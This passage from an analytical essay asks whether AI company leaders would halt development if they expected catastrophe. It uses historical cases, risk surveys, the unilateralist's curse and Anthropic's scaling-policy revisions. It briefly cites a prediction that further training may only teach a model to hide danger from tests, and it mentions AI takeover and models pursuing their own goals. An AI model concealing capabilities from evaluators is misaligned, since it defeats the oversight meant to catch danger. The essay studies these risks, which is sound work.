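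In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter in *Science* asking researchers everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new genes for toxins or for resistance to antibiotics. The other would put DNA from animal viruses, including tumour viruses, into bacteria. Two of the signatories, Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, had developed the technique these experiments would use and stood to gain a great deal from it. The signatories gave no probability of disaster and acknowledged that their concern rested on "judgments of potential rather than demonstrated risk".

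Berg later reported that scientists everywhere observed the moratorium. It lasted until February 1975, when about 140 people met at the Asilomar conference centre in California. Some participants, including James Watson, who had signed the letter, now wanted to lift the restrictions. Lawyers told the scientists that they could be liable for an accident. Participants agreed that most work could resume, with stricter precautions for experiments thought to be more dangerous, such as sealed laboratories and bacteria too weak to survive outside them. A few experiments remained off limits. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of the research, issued binding rules for its grant holders in 1976 and later relaxed them as experience suggested that the danger was small.

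So scientists stopped because disaster was possible, though nobody was sure of it. That is more restraint than the exit view requires. But they gave up only a few experiments, for less than a year, and could do plenty of other work in the meantime. Their rivals were colleagues who read the same journals and often depended on the same funders, so a laboratory that continued the experiments risked its reputation and its grants. Each could expect the others to stop, as in a stag hunt between players who trust one another.

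Commercial competition soon tested this restraint. In 1977 a San Francisco team trying to clone the gene for rat insulin used a carrier molecule before the NIH had certified it, and later reported destroying the material and starting again. In 1978 a Harvard team took its work on the human insulin gene to a high-security laboratory in England because it had no suitable laboratory at home. The biotechnology company Genentech beat the Harvard team by building the gene from chemicals, which the rules barely restricted. Most of the competitors still obeyed the rules, but they also looked for the fastest methods the rules allowed.

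The moratorium had no effect on the Soviet Union, which in the same period was secretly setting up a large programme to make biological weapons with genetic engineering. The organizers of Asilomar left biological weapons off the agenda.

### Mirror life

In December 2024, 38 scientists published a warning in *Science* about mirror bacteria, which nobody had made. Many of the molecules of life come in left-handed and right-handed forms that are mirror images of each other, and living things use only one form of each. For example, proteins consist of left-handed building blocks, and DNA contains right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would have all of these reversed.

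Biologists had regarded building a mirror bacterium, whose molecules would be mirror images of those in ordinary bacteria, as an interesting challenge. Then Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota and her colleagues warned that such a bacterium might escape much of the immune system, because immune defences often recognize invaders by the shape of their molecules. The viruses and microbes that keep ordinary bacteria in check might not be able to attack it either. They could not rule out that a mirror bacterium would spread through many ecosystems and kill a large share of plant and animal species, including people. They recommended that nobody create one unless compelling evidence showed that it would be safe, and that funders refuse to pay for the attempt. Adamala, the lead author of the warning, had been working towards a mirror bacterium herself and gave up the project.

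This danger resembles the feared AI catastrophe more closely than the danger discussed at Asilomar does, because a single careless laboratory could harm everyone. The researchers did not quantify the risk, but they considered it extraordinary and did not wait for other laboratories to stop first.

The reward they gave up was small. In terms of the two-player games, winning would have meant a scientific first and perhaps a useful way to manufacture drugs, while a disaster might have ended most complex life. When the possible loss is so much larger than the prize, even a slight increase in the danger justifies leaving. They also thought that a mirror bacterium was at least ten years away and would require a lot of investment, so no rival was about to finish one. Researchers could go on making individual mirror molecules, which may be useful as medicines because the body breaks them down slowly.

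Scientists, funders and officials discussed the warning at conferences in Paris and Manchester in 2025. Few people defended making a mirror bacterium, but researchers disagreed about where to stop. The hardest question concerned a mirror ribosome, a molecular machine for making mirror proteins. It could speed up drug research, but it would also be a large step towards a living mirror cell. AI companies face a similar problem, since a model less advanced than the one people fear can be valuable and still bring the feared one closer.

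### The Titan submersible

Stockton Rush, the chief executive of OceanGate, took more personal risk than anyone at Los Alamos. His company sold trips to the wreck of the *Titanic*, about 3,800 metres down, in a submersible called Titan. Its hull was made largely of carbon fibre, which builders of deep-diving passenger craft had avoided because it can fail suddenly under repeated pressure. Rush chose not to have an independent agency certify the vessel.

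In January 2018 David Lochridge, OceanGate's director of marine operations, reported that the company had not tested the hull adequately. Rush argued with him and fired him. According to a transcript of their meeting that investigators later released, Rush said he had no wish to die and called diving in Titan "one of the safest things I will ever do". A few weeks later more than three dozen people from the submersible industry signed a letter warning that his approach could end in catastrophe. When another expert urged him to have the craft certified, Rush replied that he took such warnings as a personal insult.

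In 2019, after a pilot noticed a crack in the first hull of the submersible Titan, OceanGate and its chief executive, Stockton Rush, cancelled that summer's dives to the *Titanic* and built a new hull. In July 2022 passengers heard a loud bang as Titan was surfacing, and its sensors then recorded a change in how the new hull responded to pressure, but the company kept diving. On 18 June 2023 the hull collapsed on the way down, killing Rush and the four people with him.

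The US National Transportation Safety Board later concluded that the bang had been a sign of damage to the hull. In a 2025 report, the US Coast Guard called the disaster preventable and blamed poor design and testing, a failure to investigate the warning signs, and a workplace where employees feared losing their jobs if they raised concerns. It also described OceanGate as short of money. The company had no close competitor in carbon-fibre dives to the *Titanic*, so the pressure came from its finances, its customers and Rush's ambitions.

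Rush knew he would die if Titan failed while he was aboard, but this made no difference because he did not believe the danger was serious. Some people expect AI executives to stop in time because they would die in the catastrophe too. Rush's case does not show what a leader with that incentive would do if he believed the danger was serious, though his decision in 2019 suggests that a crack he could see influenced him more than an expert's prediction. His case does show that a leader's willingness to share a risk is poor evidence that the risk is small.

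### The combination that no case contains

| Case | Belief in disaster at the time of the decision | Cost of stopping | Rivals | What people did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Igniting the atmosphere | Close to zero among the physicists who had done the calculations | Possibly letting Germany build the bomb first | Germany, which they believed to be active | Went on |
| Los Alamos after Germany dropped out | Some feared an arms race; few thought finishing the bomb would itself be a disaster | An unfinished weapon and, for individuals, their careers | None close to a bomb | One scientist left; nearly everyone else stayed |
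| Recombinant DNA | A possibility that nobody could quantify | A few experiments, for some months | Many laboratories, which stopped too | Stopped, then resumed under rules |
| Mirror life | A serious possibility of global disaster | A distant scientific goal | Few, and years from success | Stopped and asked others to do the same |
| Titan | The chief executive thought it very unlikely | Probably the company | None close | Went on until the hull failed |

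People held back when they had little to lose by stopping and their rivals either stopped too or were far from success. Strong belief in the danger was not required, and the biologists of 1974 stopped even though they were unsure there was any. Weak rivalry was not enough, since both the Manhattan Project and OceanGate kept going without a close competitor. Of the three conditions, having little to lose fits the five outcomes best. But five famous cases are far too few to establish a rule, and people remember them because they make good stories.

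None of the five cases combines near-certain belief in disaster, a very large reward for continuing, and a rival about to do the same thing. Compton's situation in 1942 came closest. He had the rival and the reward, but the disaster Teller suggested was only a possibility, and physicists rejected it after doing the calculations.

Any analogy from these cases to AI companies therefore rests on an assumption. The biologists in the Asilomar and mirror life cases stopped because they had little to lose, so citing them to show that AI companies would stop assumes that a strong belief in catastrophe would be enough to make companies stop while their rivals kept going. The Trinity test shows that companies would continue only if the physicists would have gone ahead even when they expected the bomb to ignite the atmosphere. Compton's memoir suggests that at least one of the project's leaders would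 have refused, though he never faced that choice.

The absence of such a case does not support either position. If people who expect disaster usually stop, they probably do so early, as Adamala and her colleagues did, before the goal is close and a rival is about to reach it. If competition keeps people from expecting disaster, there would be no such case either. A race that ended in human extinction would also be missing from the record, because no one would have survived to study it.

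## How a company's leaders come to believe, or dismiss, a danger

The exit view matters in practice only if leaders come to expect a catastrophe before the dangerous model is running. But they have a lot to gain from thinking the danger is small, and colleagues who disagree can quit.

### What people in the labs say they expect

A person's P(doom) is their estimate of the probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable disaster. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. He added that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes his post and one by his colleague Samuel Marks, who wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are".

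| Person | Stated probability | Of what | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | Over 10% | AI kills all humans within a decade | September 2026 |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" | 2025 |
| Elon Musk, founder of xAI | Up to 20% | Catastrophe from AI | By September 2026 |
| Geoffrey Hinton, formerly of Google | 10–20% | Human extinction | By September 2026 |
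| Paul Christiano, on OpenAI's board since September 2026 | 46% | Irreversible damage to humanity's future | 2023 |
| Daniel Kokotajlo, formerly of OpenAI | 70% | A very large catastrophe in which AI takes control | July 2026 |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky, a campaigner against building superintelligence | Over 95% | "Doom", not defined | By 2025 |
| Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist | Under 0.01% | "Doom", not defined | By 2025 |

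The figures for Amodei, Musk and Hinton come from Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Those for Christiano, Yudkowsky and LeCun come from *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), which cites secondary sources for them.

The estimates in the table are of different events. In the 2023 post that is the source of his 46%, Christiano put the probability of an AI takeover at only 22%. Hamamoto, a columnist who wrote about Kokotajlo's interview, complains that many people mistook Kokotajlo's 70% for a probability of extinction. Even so, Yudkowsky, who does not run a lab, is the only person in the table who is nearly certain of disaster.

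Christiano's written statements come closer to Philippon's condition than his numerical estimates do. When he joined OpenAI's board and its safety committee, he wrote that unless alignment became more reliable first, he expected humanity to permanently lose control of superintelligence, and that most people could then die. In *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, Chivers (2026) quotes him as seeing a "meaningful risk" of such a loss "in the very near term". A director who believes this might vote to stop a training run, or might keep voting to continue as long as he thinks better alignment will arrive in time.

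The risk of catastrophe over a decade is also much larger than the risk from the next model, which is what a board has to vote on. Suppose a company trains two new models a year and each of the decade's 20 models is equally dangerous. A 10% risk for the decade then comes to about 0.5% for each model, and a 50% risk to about 3.4%. Even somebody who put the risk for the decade at 90% would never have to approve a training run with a risk above about 11%.

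ZMINA's *Anthropic researcher puts risk of AI wiping out humanity at over 10%* (2026) reports that Hubinger called the risk from existing models "low" but worried about later ones that might improve themselves. Leaders who agree with him have to recognize the dangerous model when it comes, and Philippon expected that nothing would mark its arrival.

The probabilities people give in public may not match what they privately think. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic that month, wrote that executives choose sensible-sounding words for the press and express fear in private. Critics suspect instead that the companies exaggerate the danger to make their products look powerful. If Coxon is right, leaders are closer than they admit to the exit view's threshold of near certainty, though a private estimate of 30% would still be far below it.

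### What surveys of researchers add

Researchers as a group are less worried than the leaders who have given figures. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues, asking them in October 2023 about the long-run effects of AI. The median respondent put the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, at 5%. Three more direct questions about extinction or permanent disempowerment had medians of 5% or 10%. Senior researchers answered much like junior ones, so if Marks's remark about seniority is accurate, it describes something particular to the labs.

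*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports that the middle 90% of the researchers' answers to one of the three questions ran from 0% to 70%, so at most one researcher in twenty gave more than 70%. A ten-member board picked at random from these researchers would have up to a 40% chance of including at least one director that pessimistic, and practically no chance that all ten would be. Philippon's claim depends on every decision maker being convinced.

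Those answers are three years old, and AI has changed a great deal since. AI Impacts, which ran the survey, repeated it in 2024, but in October 2025 its *FAQ* still listed the results as "coming soon".

For *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) received 4,260 usable survey replies in mid-2024. When asked what one thing about AI worried them most, only 3% of researchers named existential risk. Malicious use was the most common answer, at 11%. O'Donovan and colleagues criticize Grace and colleagues for treating researchers as forecasters, which they think hides how uncertain researchers are. The two surveys' results are compatible, because a researcher can put the chance of extinction at 5% and still worry more about something that is already happening. But the 3% figure suggests that few researchers were thinking about extinction as someone nearly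 certain of it would.

The most recent forecasts are from May and June 2026. For *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of AI experts how likely AI was to cause the deaths of more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. If AI progress is rapid, the median expert puts the chance at 1% by 2030, 5% by 2050 and 10% by 2100. If progress is slow, the figures are 0.08%, 1% and 2%.

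In a survey, 272 AI risk experts were more pessimistic about lesser disasters. They judged that without new precautions, 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk were each more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe within five years, according to the University of Queensland's *Global experts assess risk of AI catastrophes* (2026). A catastrophe could mean a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or the collapse of democracy. Most people would survive such a disaster, and it might frighten leaders into changing course.

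### Who joins a lab, and who leaves

Among people who understand AI, those who end up running AI companies are mostly those whose beliefs allow them to keep building it. Somebody who is 95% sure that AGI will kill everyone is unlikely to found a company to build it. Somebody who comes to believe this while working at a lab may well resign before they are senior enough to stop anything. A board that is nearly certain of catastrophe, like the one in the exit view, may therefore be rare, because its members would have left one by one.

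This selection also favours people who combine a high estimate of the danger with a reason to carry on, usually that a rival would be more careless. Amodei's estimate, for example, is 25%, five times the median in the 2023 survey. A growing danger may not persuade such a person to stop, because it also makes the careless rival more frightening.

Coxon was 27 when he resigned from Anthropic, and had spent three years training models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) quotes his resignation post at length. He wrote that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". He thought Anthropic's staff did understand them but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they trusted no other company to be as responsible, a reason he no longer found good enough.

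He told Axios, for its *Scoop* (2026), that he had left Anthropic after four months, two months before his shares there would have vested, though he kept shares in OpenAI. He said he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety. He worried that a company under pressure to race would eventually have to cut corners, and that a sometimes excessive fear of OpenAI and China helped to justify pressing on. According to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, he was leaving the industry.

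A departure like this can lower the average level of worry at a lab without changing anybody's mind. Suppose that 20 of a lab's 100 researchers put the chance of disaster at 50% and the rest put it at 5%. The average estimate is 14%. If half of the worried researchers leave, the average falls to 10%, and the lab also loses ten people who might have objected to a dangerous training run.

But a public resignation can also change the minds of people who stay, or at least make it easier for them to speak. Hubinger and Marks both posted in reply to Coxon. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) collected similar posts from other current employees, including one by Drake Thomas of Anthropic, who wrote that he would give up all his shares for a 1% better chance of survival. Researchers who had assumed their colleagues were calmer now knew otherwise. Rotblat's colleagues at Los Alamos never had this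 chance, because security officers had forbidden him to explain why he left. Without anonymous surveys of lab staff before and after Coxon resigned, it is hard to tell whether his openness outweighed the loss of one worried employee.

Some people who leave a lab stay in the race by joining or founding another. Huamani (2026), in *‘Gambling with our lives’*, recalls that Anthropic's founders quit OpenAI in 2021 to start a company they presented as more responsible, and the two companies are now each other's chief rivals. Jan Leike publicly complained about OpenAI's priorities when he left in 2024, and he joined Anthropic within weeks. When worried people make such moves, their new lab becomes more cautious and their old one less so. That would do little harm if the most cautious lab set the pace, but a single incautious lab can be enough to cause a catastrophe.

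### When the most optimistic lab decides

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) analyses decisions that any one member of a group can make for everybody. In one of its examples, a team of scientists accidentally creates an airborne form of HIV. Most of them think it too risky to publish the discovery, but one disagrees and mentions it at a conference, and soon the details are widely known.

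The curse can occur even when no member of the group is selfish. Each member estimates, with some error, whether the step would do more good than harm, and acts if their own estimate is favourable. If the step is in fact harmful, the member who takes it will be the one whose estimate errs most towards optimism. A larger group is more likely to include someone whose error is large enough to make them act. Similarly, the bidder who most overestimates an object's value in an auction wins it and pays too much.

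Suppose the next training run would be disastrous, and each of five labs has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe. If their judgements are independent, the chance that all five hold back is 0.9^5, or about 59%. That leaves a 41% chance that at least one goes ahead and causes a disaster, even if all five are run by people who would stop as soon as they saw the danger, as the exit view predicts.

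Real labs' judgements are partly correlated, because their researchers read the same papers, use similar tests and move between companies. In the table, each lab still has a 10% chance of error. "Half correlated" means the labs all share a single judgement half the time and judge independently the rest of the time.

| Number of labs | Independent | Half correlated | Fully correlated |
|---|---|---|---|
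| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 27% | 19% | 10% |
| 5 | 41% | 25% | 10% |
| 10 | 65% | 38% | 10% |

Correlation between the labs' errors reduces the danger only if it leaves each lab's chance of error unchanged. A shared blind spot could raise that chance as well. If five labs are each wrong 10% of the time, independently of one another, at least one of them is wrong about 41% of the time. Five labs that always agreed but were wrong 41% of the time would be no safer, and no lab would dissent and raise the alarm when they were wrong.

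AI models could become a shared source of this kind of error. Kauk prompted 241 language models to estimate the probability that AI causes human extinction or something similar. The median estimate was 10%, and the middle 90% of estimates fell between 3.5% and 15.8%, a much narrower range than among researchers. Kauk thinks the models are probably reproducing their training data, which includes published polls of experts. If five labs each consulted their own model for a second opinion, they might all get the same one.

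When labs' judgements differ, they can learn from the disagreement. Suppose a training run is as likely to be dangerous as safe, and each lab judges correctly nine times out of ten. A lab that judges the run safe should put the danger at 10%. If it then learns that the other four labs have independently judged the same run dangerous, it should raise its estimate to more than 99%. Bostrom and colleagues similarly recommend that people in this position defer to the group to some extent instead of acting on their own judgement alone. Labs cannot do this if they keep their safety findings secret from one another.

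When staff move between labs, the unilateralist's curse gets a little worse. Suppose five labs each have a 10% chance of error, and worried staff then leave one lab for the other four, raising its chance to 30% and lowering theirs to 5%. The average is still 10%, but the chance that at least one lab goes ahead rises from 41% to 43%.

### Believing what pays

In the curse, errors are as likely to be pessimistic as optimistic, but a company that stands to make a fortune from AGI has a reason to err on the optimistic side. *People will try to make ASI*, an essay written as a dialogue, argues that it would be extremely convenient for a lab to believe its AI is harmless, and that a researcher with a well-paid, enjoyable job would find it extremely inconvenient to believe otherwise. The essay also predicts that a lab whose tests detect danger will keep training the model until the warning disappears,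 which may only mean that the model has learned to hide the danger.

People's wishes can influence what they conclude from evidence, which psychologists call motivated reasoning. In *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995), Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues had pairs of students negotiate over a $100,000 claim for a motorcycle accident, one as the plaintiff and one as the defendant. Both read the same papers from a real case and guessed what a judge had awarded, with a bonus for an accurate guess. Plaintiffs guessed about $18,500 more than defendants on average when students knew their side before reading, but only about $7,000 more when they learned it afterward. In the first group, 28% of pairs failed to settle, compared with 6% in the second.

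The timing suggests that having a stake changed how the students read the evidence more than how they later argued from it. AI executives already have a stake whenever they read a safety report.

Paying people to be accurate doesn't reliably remove the bias. Mayraz (2011), in *Wishful Thinking*, asked people to predict wheat prices from charts. "Farmers" earned more if the price turned out high, and "bakers" earned more if it turned out low. Their predictions couldn't affect the price, yet the farmers predicted higher prices than the bakers, and a larger bonus for accuracy did not reduce the difference. Fear can have a similar effect. Engelmann and colleagues (2024), in *Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking*, found that people were worse at recognizing a visual pattern when they knew it might bring an electric shock, especially if the pattern was ambiguous.

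Other experiments have found no such bias. Barron (2021), in *Belief Updating*, gave people good and bad news about how much money they were likely to win, and on average they responded to both much as the laws of probability require. They received clear statistical signals, whereas the students in the accident case had to interpret conflicting testimony. Evidence about whether an AI model is safe looks more like the testimony, which gives some reason to expect motivated reasoning in AI labs, though the sums of money at stake in these experiments were too small to show how strong it would be there. Staff whose careers depend on finding dangers may also be biased towards overestimating them.

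### A warning that stopped halfway: Challenger

Even when someone in an organization sees a danger clearly, the person who decides may not hear about it. On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA not to launch Challenger the next morning. Freezing weather was forecast, and they feared that the rubber O-rings sealing the boosters' joints would be too stiff to hold back hot gas. They recommended waiting until the seals were at least 12°C, the lowest temperature at any earlier launch.

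NASA's booster managers objected strongly to Thiokol's advice not to launch Challenger. One asked whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April. Thiokol's managers asked for a few minutes to talk privately, and one of them told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. The company then withdrew its objection to the launch, although its engineers had not changed their minds. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people aboard.

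The presidential commission that investigated the Challenger accident found that the top officials responsible for the launch never learned of Thiokol's first recommendation against launching or of its engineers' continuing opposition. NASA's booster managers had considered the matter settled at their level, so the top officials never had to choose between the schedule and a warning.

The warning was also weaker than it could have been. The engineers discussed the flights with damaged O-rings, which showed no clear link between damage and temperature. When the commission included the undamaged flights, it found that all four launches below 18°C had damaged O-rings, compared with three of the 20 warmer ones. *Risk Analysis of the Space Shuttle* (Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley, 1989) later calculated from data available before the launch that the chance of a catastrophic joint failure that morning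 was at least 13%, but nobody had given the managers such an estimate.

Richard Feynman, who sat on the commission that investigated the Challenger disaster, found that working engineers typically put the chance of losing a shuttle at about one in 100 per flight, while management put it at one in 100,000. The shuttles eventually flew 135 times, and two were lost. At AI labs, at least some warnings have reached the leadership. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in September 2026 that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer", as quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*.

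### Leaders who would not count it as a loss

A leader might also see the danger clearly and not mind. Philippon's example of a director who might think it acceptable for an AGI to kill everyone was Larry Page, a founder of Google who sits on Alphabet's board. Philippon's source was a December 2023 Business Insider article, which retold a story about an argument between Page and Elon Musk at a party in Napa Valley.

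The physicist Max Tegmark, who was there, describes the argument in his book *Life 3.0* (2017). He recalls Page saying that digital life was the natural next step in cosmic evolution, and accusing Musk of being a "speciesist" for favouring carbon-based life over silicon-based life. Musk has told the story many times. The New York Times dated the party to 2015, but Walter Isaacson's biography of Musk dates the quarrel to 2013. These accounts come from Musk and other guests, not from Page.

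Page does not welcome the death of everyone alive in any of these accounts of his argument with Musk. In Tegmark's version, Page expected that letting digital minds develop freely would almost certainly turn out well, so he may have disagreed with Musk more about the danger than about the value of human life. The story is fair evidence that Page once had an unusual attitude to machines replacing people, but we can't infer much from it about how he would vote if DeepMind's engineers told him that the next model would probably kill his family.

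If a leader held the view Philippon described, no probability of extinction would be high enough to stop them. In the August post's model of two rivals, a company that minds a catastrophe only a tenth as much as it wants to win should race at any risk below 91%, even if its rival holds back. A company that doesn't mind a catastrophe at all should race whatever the risk.

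## What companies have promised to do

Leaders who want to avoid a catastrophe can promise in advance, while they can still think calmly, to stop if they expect one. Several AI companies have made such promises, some in a single sentence and others in long policies. Most of the detailed policies give the company more freedom to continue if a rival is careless.

### Leaders who say they would stop

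In November 2026, Amodei said "we would stop" if Anthropic no longer believed safe AI was possible. Read literally, this is a promise to leave the race whatever rivals do. But he also argues for continuing because authoritarian states must not build AI first, and he does not explain why he would let them do so if Anthropic lost that belief. The condition is also hard to meet, since a leader who saw a 30% chance of disaster from the next model could still believe that safe AI was possible with more care or time.

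Amodei's view of risk makes the condition harder to meet. He thinks the right choices can make the dangers of building AI very small, and rejects the idea that it is like rolling dice with fixed odds. Someone who believes this will probably respond to a frightening test result by adding precautions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts this view without arguing for it, and says that only this view could justify Anthropic's strategy of leading the field in order to improve it. If so, Amodei would have to give up the company's reason for existing before his promise took effect.

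He has also said he might extend the company's current training delay if its progress on safety and security by January is unsatisfactory, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026).

OpenAI's chief scientist went almost as far two months earlier. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) wrote that OpenAI would "unilaterally withhold further scaling as needed". Scaling means training models with more computing power, which he considers the main source of progress. He did not say how much danger would make this necessary, and in the same sentence he called for broader interventions. He thought the best argument for quickly training much smarter models was the need to defend against other people's AI. That argument gets stronger as rivals become more dangerous, but he warned against using it to excuse recklessness and called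 racing at all costs absurd.

Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft's AI division, told Bloomberg in December 2025 that Microsoft would stop developing a system that might run away from its makers. He had less to give up than Amodei or Pachocki, because Microsoft's contract with OpenAI had barred it from pursuing AGI by itself until a recent renegotiation, and its models were behind the leaders'.

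At Davos in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind whether he would support a pause if every other company and country joined in. He said he thought so, but he did not commit to stopping alone.

Elon Musk signed an open letter in March 2023 calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, and founded xAI the same year. In July 2025, while presenting a new xAI model, he said he had partly reconciled himself to the possibility that AI would turn out badly, because he would at least like to be alive to see it. Philippon did not consider that a leader might expect disaster, think it inevitable, and prefer to take part.

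### The same leaders on slowing down alone

Amodei and Pachocki signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the employees' letter on the pressure that keeps companies from slowing down alone. Meta AI's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, Jasjeet Sekhon, also appear on the version with 1,171 signatures. The signatories want tools for slowing down but do not ask anyone to use them yet. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, commented that he would like labs to start designing such mechanisms voluntarily, before the government gets involved.

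Amodei and Hassabis had discussed the same problem on stage at Davos. Both said they would prefer slower progress, which Hassabis thought would take coordination. Amodei said that American companies could not slow down because geopolitical adversaries were building the same technology about as fast, and an agreement with them would be very hard to enforce. He argued that if the United States stopped selling advanced chips to China, the contest would be between him and Hassabis, and he was confident that the two of them could work something out.

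Amodei was describing something closer to a stag hunt than a prisoner's dilemma between the two labs, along with an outsider neither lab trusts. However, nobody is about to test the agreement, which makes it easy to be confident about it.

Amodei and Pachocki can consistently hold that no lab can risk slowing down now and that their own labs would stop if the danger were extreme. In the August post's model, the surer a company is of disaster, the less confident it needs to be that its rival will hold back before it does so itself. Leo Gao's remark that nobody is willing to stop alone may therefore be true given what the leaders believe now, but not if they held the beliefs Philippon had in mind.

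### The pause that Anthropic promised in 2023

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. It consisted largely of if-then commitments, or promises to take a set step once a stated danger sign appears. For example, Anthropic would have to introduce stricter safeguards if a model became able to help people make biological weapons. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by Williams and Freund for the research organization GovAI, explains that Anthropic also committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. The company described this as a public commitment to measures that "will keep risks below acceptable levels".

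Even the original promise said Anthropic might loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a clearly bad actor racing towards imminent global catastrophe, if its AI could help to stop that actor. The second version, from October 2024, made this exception much broader. Anthropic could lower its safeguards if any other developer had passed one of Anthropic's danger thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent precautions. It would then have to make a serious case to the US government for regulation. Williams and Freund conclude that all the commitments were conditional in principle, but that Anthropic let people believe the promise to pause was binding.

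Anthropic introduced the first stricter safeguards it needed without having to choose between pausing and breaking its word. In May 2025 it activated the third of its safety levels, which included filters to keep its models from helping with chemical and biological weapons. The company later reported that it had done this alone and at reasonable cost.

### Why Anthropic withdrew the promise

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic removed its promise to pause. In version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company explains that the overall danger depends on every developer. If one paused while others pressed on without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company could no longer do useful safety research. This is the argument about added risk again, but with the assumption that the careful company's continued development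 lowers the total risk. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons in its announcement. The danger thresholds had been much harder to apply than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer show that they were safe, but the tests were too weak to show that they were dangerous. A long laboratory trial was inconclusive, partly because stronger models were available by the time such studies ended. Governments had also done less than Anthropic had hoped. Some of the later safeguards might be impossible for one company to provide alone. RAND had judged that protection against the most capable state hackers was not currently possible and would probably require help from national security agencies.

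Anthropic could have defined the remaining safeguards so loosely that it was sure to meet them. It rejected this option as contrary to the spirit of the policy.

Williams and Freund report another reason for the rewrite, from Holden Karnofsky, who led it. Crossing a threshold could bring very costly safeguards or even a pause, so the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that it had crossed one. This is a serious problem for any if-then commitment, because when acknowledging a danger would have serious consequences for the company, its leaders are more prone to the motivated reasoning that keeps them from seeing it.

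Anthropic was close to one such threshold at the time. On 10 February, Anthropic (2026) announced that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed the threshold for automating the work of an entry-level researcher. It added that ruling this out was getting harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like. Crossing the threshold would have obliged Anthropic to explain how it had dealt with the risk of models pursuing goals of their own. Two weeks later, the new policy dropped that threshold. The timing doesn't prove a motive, especially since Anthropic published a report on the model's sabotage risk anyway, but the company withdrew its promise when keeping it was about to become demanding.

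### What Anthropic is still committed to

Version 3.4 of the policy took effect on 8 July 2026, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current on 2 December. Its appendix on competitors contains the remaining commitments to delay. The first two rows of the appendix's table cover "highly capable" models, those that cross the policy's threshold for automating AI research.

| Situation | What Anthropic would do |
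|---|---|
| It has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor soon will | Delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, has strong safeguards | Match or exceed those safeguards, and delay until it can |
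| A competitor has a clearly better precaution that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |
| A careless competitor is close behind or ahead | No commitment to delay, although it "would strongly consider pausing" |

The last row is based on a gap in the appendix and a general statement in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) about cases the appendix doesn't cover. The lock-in and exit views disagree about this case, which the policy leaves to the company's judgement. In the first row, Anthropic promises to burn a lead, in Carlsmith's sense, and to stop once the lead is gone.

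The conditions for delay are hard to meet. If Anthropic had four relevant competitors, each with an independent 80% chance of having strong safeguards, the chance that all four had them would be only 41%. A single competitor without them would release Anthropic from the commitment in the second row. Anthropic would also need strong evidence about safeguards that its competitors may keep secret, and it concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether a situation applies.

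Williams and Freund explain that Anthropic's old policy began with strict safeguards, which the company could relax if others were careless. The new policy begins with weaker safeguards, which Anthropic will strengthen if others do the same or if it has a clear lead. So when nobody knows what the others are doing, Anthropic may now continue where the old policy called for restraint. In a stag hunt, such a change in the default can decide whether everyone holds back or everyone races.

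Version 3.0 also introduced a procedure for continuing when the industry poses a high risk. Anthropic may argue that its own models add relatively little to the danger that others would create anyway. If it does, it must publish an analysis of its competitors, describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation, and get explicit approval from its board and from the trust that helps oversee the company. The procedure doesn't set a level of danger above which this argument is no longer acceptable.

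Later revisions changed less. In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it could pause in any circumstances, and said this had always been true. In July it stopped promising to show unredacted risk reports to all staff with regular clearance, and promised instead to show them to at least 200 employees.

### The threshold that Anthropic says it has met

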